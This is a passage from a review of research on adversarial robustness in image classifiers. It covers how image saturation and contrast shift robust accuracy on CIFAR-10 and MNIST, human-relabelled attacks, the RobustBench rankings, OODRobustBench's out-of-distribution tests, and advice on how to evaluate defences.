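where p is the saturation level and the sign is +1 for values above 0.5 and −1 for values below it. Take a value of 0.6 at level 16. Then 2x − 1 is 0.2, which to the power of 1/8 is 0.818, and half of that plus 0.5 is about 0.91. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull values towards grey, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1.

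The attacker's budget was 8/255 throughout. The last column of the table, derived from the formula, gives the number of original brightness levels, out of 256, that an attacker can push across mid-grey after saturation.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Levels an attacker can push across mid-grey |
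|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 64 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 16 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 4 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 2 |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0 |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0 |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% on the fully saturated ones, while the same networks' clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Full saturation destroys information, since even a network with standard training dropped to 80.3%. But nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy had appeared by saturation level 8, where standard training still gave 93.3%.

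The last column suggests a reason. The two brightness values closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128, and level 8 moves them to 0.375 and 0.625. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, is too small to move a pixel from one side of mid-grey to the other. A network that first rounded every value to 0 or 1 would therefore be immune to the attack, and would be right about 80% of the time, like the standard network on fully saturated images. The adversarially trained networks scored almost exactly that. A network could thus resist the attack at these levels by rounding, which has nothing to do with recognising animals, though this doesn't prove that the trained networks learned to round.

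Saturation also changed which network had the higher robust accuracy. On the original images, a network a quarter as wide scored 45.5%, against 43.2% for the wider one. At saturation level 8, the wider network led by 78.1% to 74.9%. Rankings of clean accuracy mostly held on the rebuilt test sets, but this reversal is a reason not to assume the same for robust accuracy.

### Smoother digits, brighter photographs and outlines of clothes

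For MNIST, Ding and colleagues went the other way and made the digits less black and white. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the average wherever it was brighter than the original, which gives the strokes a soft grey edge. With the strongest smoothing, standard training still gave 99.0% clean accuracy, compared with 99.3% on the original digits. Robust accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.1%. When they instead rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, it rose to 98.1%. (Their figure for the original digits is higher than the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues, who report the strongest of several attacks, so the comparison to make is between their own runs.)

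These alterations are artificial, but cameras and photo software make similar ones. Gamma correction, a common way to adjust exposure, replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. It changes a mid-grey value of 0.5 to 0.66 when γ is 0.6, and to 0.38 when γ is 1.4. Ding and colleagues applied five values of γ in this range to CIFAR-10. Standard training gave nearly the same clean accuracy each time, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. The measured robustness of a defence could therefore differ considerably between two datasets that show the same scenes at different exposures.

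Researchers who find MNIST too easy often use Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Ding and colleagues also ran an edge detector over its images, reducing each garment to a black-and-white outline.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

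The outlines contain less information and are harder to classify, but they are much easier to defend. So a dataset can be harder to classify than MNIST and still be an easy test of security.

### Proofs of robustness on black-and-white digits

Certification replaces attacks with a proof that no permitted change to an image alters the network's answer. One method computes the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, if two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. Applying the same reasoning layer by layer gives a range for each class's score. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

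Ding and colleagues used a more elaborate method of this kind, with a budget of 0.3. The provable robust error, which is the share of test images for which the proof failed, was 3.00% on MNIST digits rounded to pure black and white and 37.70% on the original digits. On the rounded digits, the network got 2.35% wrong even without an attack.

Rounding is again the obvious explanation. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the range from which a change of 0.3 can cross the midpoint. Rounding the input is therefore a simple defence. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found that the network by Mądry and colleagues did not do much better than rounding. Both defences are also narrow. In *Ensemble Adversarial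 Training*, the accuracy of each fell below 50% when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees and five random pixels were flipped before the attack.

The 37.70% now reflects the methods of 2019 more than it reflects MNIST. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retuned a range of training methods and ran them all on one network design. The best certified accuracy on the original MNIST digits was 93.95% at a budget of 0.3, an error of about 6%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was about 35%. The best accuracy against actual attacks was 95.02% on MNIST and 42.48% on CIFAR-10. So better methods have nearly closed the gap between original and rounded digits, but not the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

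### Why ordinary accuracy survives the change

The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on it. Ding and colleagues point out that an invertible change to the images doesn't change the Bayes error, because a classifier can undo the change and then apply the old rule. But an attacker alters the image after the change, and undoing the change may turn a small alteration into a large one. For example, if the images are saturated at level 16, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken a pixel that was originally 0.9 so much that undoing the saturation gives 0.73. On the original image, the same budget could only lower the pixel to 0.87.

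The main example uses artificial pictures in which each pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the first version, the label depends on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. The boundary between the classes is a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space of images in two, and a classifier that uses it makes no errors. An attacker succeeds only if the first value is within ε of 0.5, which is true of a fraction 2ε of the pictures, or 6.3% when ε = 8/255.

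An invertible map can rearrange these pictures so that the label depends on whether the *average* of all the values is above 0.5. The boundary is again a hyperplane and the best classifier still makes no errors. But the average of 3,072 random values hardly ever strays far from 0.5. Its standard deviation is about 0.005, while an attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 moves it by 0.031. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is now at least

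1 − 1 / (4dε²)

where d is the number of values. With d = 3,072, this is 92%, and it approaches 100% as d grows.

This shows that robustness can collapse while clean accuracy stays perfect, but it doesn't show that the same effect explains the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues also used concentration of measure to show that no accurate classifier is robust if images are spread evenly over the sample space. Real images aren't spread evenly, and the rounded digits gave the opposite result, with 3.00% error.

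### Two explanations that fell short

Ding and colleagues tested two reasons why saturation might help. The first was that it leaves the attacker less room, because a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, while a pixel at 0.5 can move in both. Across an image's 3,072 values, this shrinks the average volume of permitted changes by a factor of about 2^2,990 between the original CIFAR-10 images and the fully saturated ones. To test whether this mattered, they let the attacker go below 0 and above 1, which makes the volume equal for all images. Robust accuracy barely changed, falling from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the saturated ones, so most of the lost volume had evidently been of no use to the attack.

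The second explanation was that saturation moves the classes further apart. They measured this by the L2 distance from images in one class to their nearest neighbours in the others, which tended to rise and fall with robust accuracy. To test whether distance alone explained the differences in robust accuracy, they lowered the contrast of the original and the rounded MNIST digits until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version. At this equal distance, robust accuracy was 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the original ones and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

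Ding and colleagues did not test the idea that attacks work by pushing pixels across mid-grey, but it fits this result better. Lowering the contrast of the rounded digits moved their pixels from 0 and 1 to about 0.09 and 0.91, so a change of 0.3 still could not push them across mid-grey. Smoothing creates grey pixels that such a change can push across. The explanation is probably incomplete, though, because Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy responds differently to the number of training images on rounded MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, even though both consist entirely of zeros and ones.

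### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have rerun the whole design since, but several groups have tested parts of it. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) reports on four other classifiers, some of them linear, distinguishing two CIFAR-10 classes. All four were more robust after full saturation but less accurate on unattacked images. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared five datasets and found that image size and contrast play key roles in whether attacks and defences succeed.

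An image's background can also affect its robustness. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) gave each MNIST digit its own kind of background, and networks under attack then confused the digits that had related backgrounds. It also found that the most robust cat pictures in CIFAR-10 had pure white backgrounds, and that a new background could make a vulnerable picture robust.

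Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, changed the task and kept the images the same, the reverse of what Ding and colleagues did. They laid MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 pictures, each at half strength, then trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object. After the first round of training, the digit classifiers were more robust than the object classifiers, but less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST. So the task and the images both contribute to the gap in robustness between MNIST and CIFAR-10. This evidence is weaker than it could be, because they used a simple one-step attack and no adversarial training.

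More recent work addresses the question less directly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) describe the sensitivity reported by Ding and colleagues as critical. They trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns, and the networks' resistance carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to different colours. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) revisits a set of CIFAR-10 training images altered to contain mainly features that are hard to attack. A network trained normally on these images is still less robust than an adversarially trained one, and at some attack strengths most successful attacks on it still exploit fragile features. Altering the training images evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will learn only the robust features in them.

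Robust accuracy therefore depends on the dataset as well as the defence. "Adversarial training gives 43%" is incomplete without a description of the images, because changing even their contrast can move the figure by more than 30 points. These experiments don't predict how any deployed system would behave, because Ding and colleagues trained and tested each network on images altered in the same way, whereas a deployed network has to handle whatever images come from cameras and attackers.

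### When a permitted change alters the digit

All of these scores assume that an attack within the budget does not change the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST by trying to change the digit that people see.

Their program took a test digit and searched for a similar-looking training image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. They then asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

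| Budget per pixel | Made by | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All the people gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

Robust networks did worse on these images than an undefended one. On images where people saw a new digit at the usual budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, and the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues never did. These percentages come from few images, but Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same pattern in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), where they trained their own networks and tested them on hand-altered digits from Tramèr and colleagues. The networks' labels matched people's 80.0%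 of the time with standard training and 57.9% with adversarial training.

Certification doesn't help, because even a correct proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same, and altering an image can change the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

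The same problem affects the 93.95% certified accuracy at 0.3. If about a quarter of digits can become another digit within that budget, a classifier that always followed human judgement would change its answer for those digits, so it could be certified on at most about three quarters of the test set. The one-quarter estimate comes from only 50 digits, but a score near 94% looks too high to be desirable.

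Because MNIST's pixels are black and white, a classifier can round its input and so ignore any change below about 0.5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this example. An attacker can add a grey stroke that people see clearly, but rounding erases it.

A classifier can make this mistake and still score well on the test set because MNIST contains few digits that would reveal it. MNIST's makers centred and cleaned the digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite dataset made this way might not include the digits they altered. They also show that MNIST contains clues that are too robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in handwriting generally. A network that relies on such clues can have high robust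 accuracy while ignoring the features people use to recognise digits.

Adding altered digits to the training set is hard because someone has to label them. When Rauter and colleagues used the labels assigned by the program that generated the digits, a standard network's clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten people, it was 95.0%. When they trained the network on both these digits and ordinary attacks, it resisted 79.0% of ordinary attacks, down from 88.9% when trained on ordinary attacks alone, and its labels matched people's on 71.0% of the altered digits, up from 57.9%.

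The usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, but changes within it can still alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 500 million images, most of them generated, and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. They judged 727 invalid because the image either no longer showed anything clearly or now showed something else, such as a different animal.

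Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, and about 96% of the valid ones. The panel was small, with three colleagues and a language model, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. Still, changed labels can't explain a gap of about 17 points on the valid images, so most of the network's failures on CIFAR-10 are real errors.

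## How robust classifiers fare on images from outside their dataset

Ding and colleagues trained a new network for each altered version of CIFAR-10. Measuring how much robustness a network keeps when the images change after training requires many networks tested in the same way, and most of these come from RobustBench, a public ranking.

### How RobustBench scores a defence

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences against adversarial examples, to separate those that work from those that only make the usual attacks fail. Researchers had by then written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences helped. The ranking covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has as many small images as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes) and ImageNet, but not MNIST.

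AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network. Two change the image in small steps that raise the loss, adjusting the step size automatically, and each uses a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, the black-box Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. Each attack runs only on images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

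The people who run RobustBench test models with AutoAttack themselves, and if another attack lowers a score further, they publish the lower score too. AutoAttack gave lower figures than the original papers for almost all the models. In late 2020, RobustBench listed the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack, slightly below the 45.8% they had reported. Four other published defences scored below 1.5%.

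Croce and colleagues rank only classifiers whose outputs respond to small changes in the input, that always give the same answer for the same image, and that don't run a search for each image. Defences that break these rules usually make attacks harder to compute without making the classifier much safer. The rules exclude MagNet when it picks its autoencoder at random, Defense-GAN because it searches for a matching image, and diffusion purifiers because they add random noise. The ranking therefore consists mostly of adversarially trained networks and is little help in judging defences that model natural images directly.

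### The leading scores

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with the best ordinary classifiers. These were the leaders in July 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Models listed | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
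| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. When a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the technique replaces it with that average, so small disturbances to the value have no effect.

An attacker who alters randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images to fool the leading L∞ network would need to try about four on average to succeed. With unaltered images, the attacker would need about 16, compared with 200 against the best ordinary classifier, because the robust network misclassifies nearly 13 times as many.

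The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best current defence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for a network that compares each image with averages computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that standard attacks work poorly on such a network, so the figure comes from a purpose-built test and isn't directly comparable with those in the ranking.

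### Enlarging the stand-in dataset

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from extra training images, as one might expect if robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 images from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and labeled them with a classifier. Gowal and colleagues also used scraped images, then in 2021 replaced them with images from generative models trained on CIFAR-10. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) did the same with a better diffusion model.

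| Work | Extra training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | None | 57.14% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | Scraped | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Scraped | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Generated | about 66% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) | Generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | Generated, 300 million different images | 73.71% |

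These networks differ in size and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The two 2020 networks by Gowal and colleagues give the fairest comparison because they share a design. Scraped images account for most of the nearly nine-point gap between them.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones, varying only the proportions. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with CIFAR-10 alone, 73.8% with 90% generated images, and 73.6% with only generated images. They used a weaker attack than AutoAttack for this comparison, so all three figures are probably a little high. Vision transformers also overfit small datasets easily, so other networks may gain less from generated images.

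Bartoldson and colleagues likewise trained a network entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

### How far more images can take a network

To find out whether this progress could continue, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

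loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match CIFAR-10, so the formula can estimate the effect of training on unlimited images that match it perfectly. Even then, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

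Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated human accuracy at about 90%, and they take the agreement as a sign that the limit is real. On the attacked images that fooled their best network, the three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The 90% estimate assumes that people would label all the images that didn't fool the network correctly. In 39% of the cases that the researchers judged invalid, most of the people had chosen the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing picture of something else.

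The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the attacks targeted the network and not the people. People also misread more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some of their errors come from pictures that were already hard to recognise. Both estimates are for CIFAR-10 pictures, so they don't show how the networks would do on pictures from elsewhere.

### The same networks on other images

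In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how robust classifiers perform on images from outside their dataset. Of the 706 networks they used, 187 came from RobustBench and other published work, and they trained the rest themselves. They ran about 60,700 evaluations, changing either the images or the type of attack.

The tests of networks trained on CIFAR-10 used four other collections with the same ten classes. One was CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set on which ordinary accuracy had fallen. Another, CIFAR-10-R, consists of renditions such as drawings and sculptures. The tests also applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and low contrast, to the original test images, each at five strengths. ImageNet networks faced the same corruptions and four other collections, for a total of 23 kinds of image change across both groups. The attacker's budget stayed the same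 as in training.

The six unfamiliar attacks used the original test images. Two were ordinary attacks that make small changes to an image, but with a higher limit on the size of the change or a different norm for measuring it. The others recoloured the image, bent it slightly, or limited the change using a learned measure of how similar two images look to people.

Li and colleagues report that robustness fell on average by 18%, 31% and 24% for three groups of networks. These are percentage points of robust accuracy, not shares of the original score, and each averages the drops from the two kinds of change:

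| Training | Drop on other images | Drop under other attacks | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 points | 42 points | 31 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 24 points |

The relative losses are much larger. The best network in the CIFAR-10 table, by Zekai Wang and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 70.8% on the original test images. This falls to 44.5% on other images and 35.8% under other attacks. The average of those two figures is 40.1%, a relative loss of 43%.

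Li and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more robustness on other images, which is true in percentage points. The weakest adversarially trained network in the same table falls from 43.3% to 25.1%, a loss of 18 points, while the best one loses 31. But the weakest network's loss is 42% of its robustness, almost the same share as the best one's. Better scores on CIFAR-10 do bring better scores on other images, though each point gained on CIFAR-10 brings less than a point elsewhere.

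Part of the drop may come from the fixed limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel. Low contrast lowered robustness by 32 points on average and fog by 30, far more than most corruptions, and both bring an object's brightness closer to its background's. If fog reduces the difference between a bird and the sky from 0.2 to 0.1, a change of 8/255 per pixel goes from 16% of the difference to 31%, so the attacker is in effect twice as strong. Ding and colleagues found that contrast affects robust accuracy even in networks trained on the altered images. CIFAR-10-R, where robustness fell by 38 points, probably needs a different explanation, because its pictures differ in content and style.

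### A nearly straight line

Across the CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, robust accuracy on the original test images predicts robust accuracy after a change quite well. In the formulas below, r is the robust accuracy on the original test images, in percent. R² measures how well a line fits the data, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect fit. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

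| Change | Fitted line | R² | If r = 70% | If r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other image collections | 0.64r − 6.30 | 0.99 | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| Corrupted images | 0.79r − 4.16 | 0.98 | 51.1% | 74.8% |
| Larger budget or another norm | 0.66r + 13.11 | 0.98 | 59.3% | 79.1% |
| Recolouring, bending and perceptual attacks | 0.37r + 0.67 | 0.62 | 26.6% | 37.7% |

A gain of ten points on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a gain of about six points on other collections of the same kinds of object. Researchers already knew of a linear trend for ordinary accuracy, but the FAQ on the OODRobustBench website explains that this didn't guarantee one for robustness, because improving either accuracy or robustness tends to reduce the other. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had no evident relation to robust accuracy on the changed images.

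The line for the last group of attacks combines very different results. R² was 0.83 for recolouring, 0.10 for bending, and 0.29 and 0.02 for the two attacks based on perceptual similarity. A network's ranking against the usual attacks therefore barely predicts how well it resists some of the others.

Individual networks can also depart far from the trend. One by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd place on the original images to 57th overall. A network by Pang and colleagues rose from 70th to 3rd because it did unusually well against unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues didn't establish why the first network did so badly under noise. They noticed that the networks that depart from the trend tend to be good ones, which is a problem for anyone using the trend line to predict the best future defence.

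### The forecast for existing methods

Li and colleagues extend the lines to a network with perfect robustness on its own test set. They predict that its robustness would average 66% over other collections and corruptions if it were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, and 43% if it were trained on ImageNet. Against unfamiliar attacks, they predict 52% for both. In the conference version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), they say they also verified that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness outside their dataset.

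This seems a reasonable forecast for networks somewhat better than today's. The ceiling is much less certain, because no network they tested on CIFAR-10 was far above 70% and the result depends on the scale used. Recht and colleagues converted accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, where a perfect score on one test implies a perfect score on the other. If we redraw the line for other image collections as a straight line on that scale, through its values at r = 40% and r = 70%, the two versions differ by only about one percentage point halfway between. At r = 90%, however, the original line gives 51% and the new one 61%, and at r = 99% they give 57% and 85%.

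The ImageNet forecast also depends on which collections go into the average. One of the four, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong. These are reasonably close to what an attacker looking for natural mistakes would submit, but they don't represent ordinary users' photographs well.

### Whether generated images add anything new

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 computes its pictures from 50,000 training images and some random numbers. Any information in them about frogs or trucks must come from the training images or from assumptions built into the generator's design. CIFAR-10 leaves out pickup trucks and has too many stealth aircraft, so a generator that imitates it faithfully will have the same faults.

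Even so, generated pictures can be useful. A thousand points read off a smooth curve fitted to 20 measurements contain no new measurements, but they would help a learning method that otherwise memorises the original 20 and gives erratic answers in between. Adversarial training has a similar problem on CIFAR-10, where much of the resistance a network learns on its training images disappears on test images. Generated pictures fill the gaps between training images, provided the generator's assumptions about what lies there are about right.

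Similarly, the RobustBench ranking flags networks trained on extra data but does not flag an entry that used a million synthetic images.

A generator can't improve its FID, the usual measure of its quality, by going beyond its dataset. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real pictures from the dataset, and a score of zero means that the statistics match. The generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used had scores from 35.5 down to 1.65. A lower score means a closer match to CIFAR-10, so a generator's score would get worse if it started to produce realistic pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes.

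The results in Li and colleagues allow a comparison of scraped and generated pictures, using two networks by Gowal and colleagues:

| Extra training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on other images | Clean accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | 66.0% | 42.6% | 73.2% |
| Generated | 66.2% | 42.8% | 70.7% |

Training on generated images gave as much robustness as training on scraped ones, but slightly lower clean accuracy. Across a wider set of networks, Li and colleagues found that adding either kind of data improved robustness on images from outside the dataset by more than the linear trend predicts. Scraped images had a clear advantage only against unfamiliar attacks.

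This suggests that generated pictures help outside CIFAR-10 as well as inside it. But the scraped pictures came from Tiny Images, as CIFAR-10 did, so the experiment compares an imitation of CIFAR-10 with more pictures from the same source. It doesn't show the effect of adding photographs from phones or security cameras, where real pictures might help most.

### Which datasets researchers use

The best count of datasets comes from research on a different threat, backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model during training so that it misbehaves when a secret pattern appears in the input. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 on defences against these attacks. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The team also tested some of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that good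 results on the easy datasets did not carry over to the harder ones.

No comparable count seems to exist for adversarial examples. The closest substitute is the RobustBench list in Bunzel, where 118 of the 186 entries (63%) are for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The entries are models, not papers, and RobustBench accepts only these three datasets, so we can't tell from these figures how many researchers still use MNIST or their own photographs.

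Robust networks are easier to obtain for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, and that affects later research. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies attacks prepared on one network and used on another. It uses 71 defended networks from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 but only 21 for ImageNet. It also uses undefended networks from two other public collections, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 81 for ImageNet.

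Some recent papers still draw broad conclusions from CIFAR-10 alone. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked older classifiers that work from the directions of edges in a picture. They conclude that vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems". They used only CIFAR-10 pictures, and in preliminary tests the four classical classifiers labelled only 23% to 41% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks clearly worked on these classifiers, but this is weak evidence for a claim about image classification in general.

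### The case for small datasets

The most practical reason to use CIFAR-10 is that it requires less computation. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. Adversarial training multiplies the computation, because the usual version attacks every training image in ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations to train, even on CIFAR-10's small pictures. To save computation, Wang tested on only 5,000 ImageNet images and fine-tuned on 10,000. RobustBench also uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, so a score near 62% has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

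Comparability is at least as important. When hundreds of networks are tested on the same images with the same attacks and budget, researchers can't easily make a new method look better by choosing a convenient test. The linear trends in OODRobustBench add some support, since networks mostly keep their CIFAR-10 ranking on other images.

The third argument is that a defence that fails on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to succeed on anything harder. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly worry that protecting much larger models may be impractical if researchers can't solve this "toy" problem. The argument seems right as a rule for rejecting defences that an attacker has broken completely, and following it would have saved a good deal of work on MagNet.

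A poor score on CIFAR-10 doesn't reliably show that a method will do poorly on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues point out that for years WideResNets, an older type of network, led the CIFAR-10 ranking while vision transformers led on ImageNet. Anyone who had used CIFAR-10 to choose which designs to try on ImageNet would have dropped the better one. The transformers did poorly on CIFAR-10 because it has too few images for them, and they overtook the WideResNets there once Wu and colleagues added generated images to the training data.

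Success on a small dataset is weaker evidence about natural images in general than failure is. A network can do well on CIFAR-10 by learning regularities that other images lack, and training on hundreds of millions of imitations of CIFAR-10 images gives it ample opportunity to learn them. The best CIFAR-10 networks are still more robust on other images than weaker ones are, so they have evidently learned more than the dataset's quirks. But robustness can fall from 71% on CIFAR-10 to 44% on other images, so the first figure alone would mislead someone choosing a network for wider use.

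### Advice on evaluation

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues is mostly about checking that an attack was strong enough. Besides adaptive attacks, it recommends some simple checks. An attack with many small steps should do better than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. Allowing larger changes to the image should never make the attacker less successful, and with no limit every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty and the defence's score too high. The guide also asks researchers to publish their code and trained models so that others can try to break them.

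Standard tests such as AutoAttack made part of this routine, but Croce and colleagues still invite adaptive attacks, partly to stop people from tuning defences to the four standard attacks. They say some attacks may likewise have overfitted to two well-known defences, because researchers had tested new attacks on those defences so often.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates more of the checking. Before the main test, it checks for signs that a defence is only hiding the slope of the loss, for instance by comparing how often white-box and black-box attacks succeed. It then tests the network against changes of several sizes under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, because a network can do well under one norm and badly under another. The ten networks used to validate it all came from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, so the main evidence for this newer tool also comes from CIFAR-10 images.

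Bunzel wants every paper to compare a robust network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary one, so that readers can see how much accuracy is lost in making the network robust. Bartoldson and colleagues would remove attacked images that people can no longer label correctly. Abad and colleagues ask for tests on harder datasets and against attackers who know the defence.

The most useful advice on how well a dataset stands in for natural images comes from Li and colleagues, who want robustness tests on other images to become standard. These tests can take little extra work. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, a fifth of the official test set, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 can label them without further training. Defences that reject inputs would also need to be tested for the share of unaltered images from other sources that they reject, which robust accuracy doesn't include.
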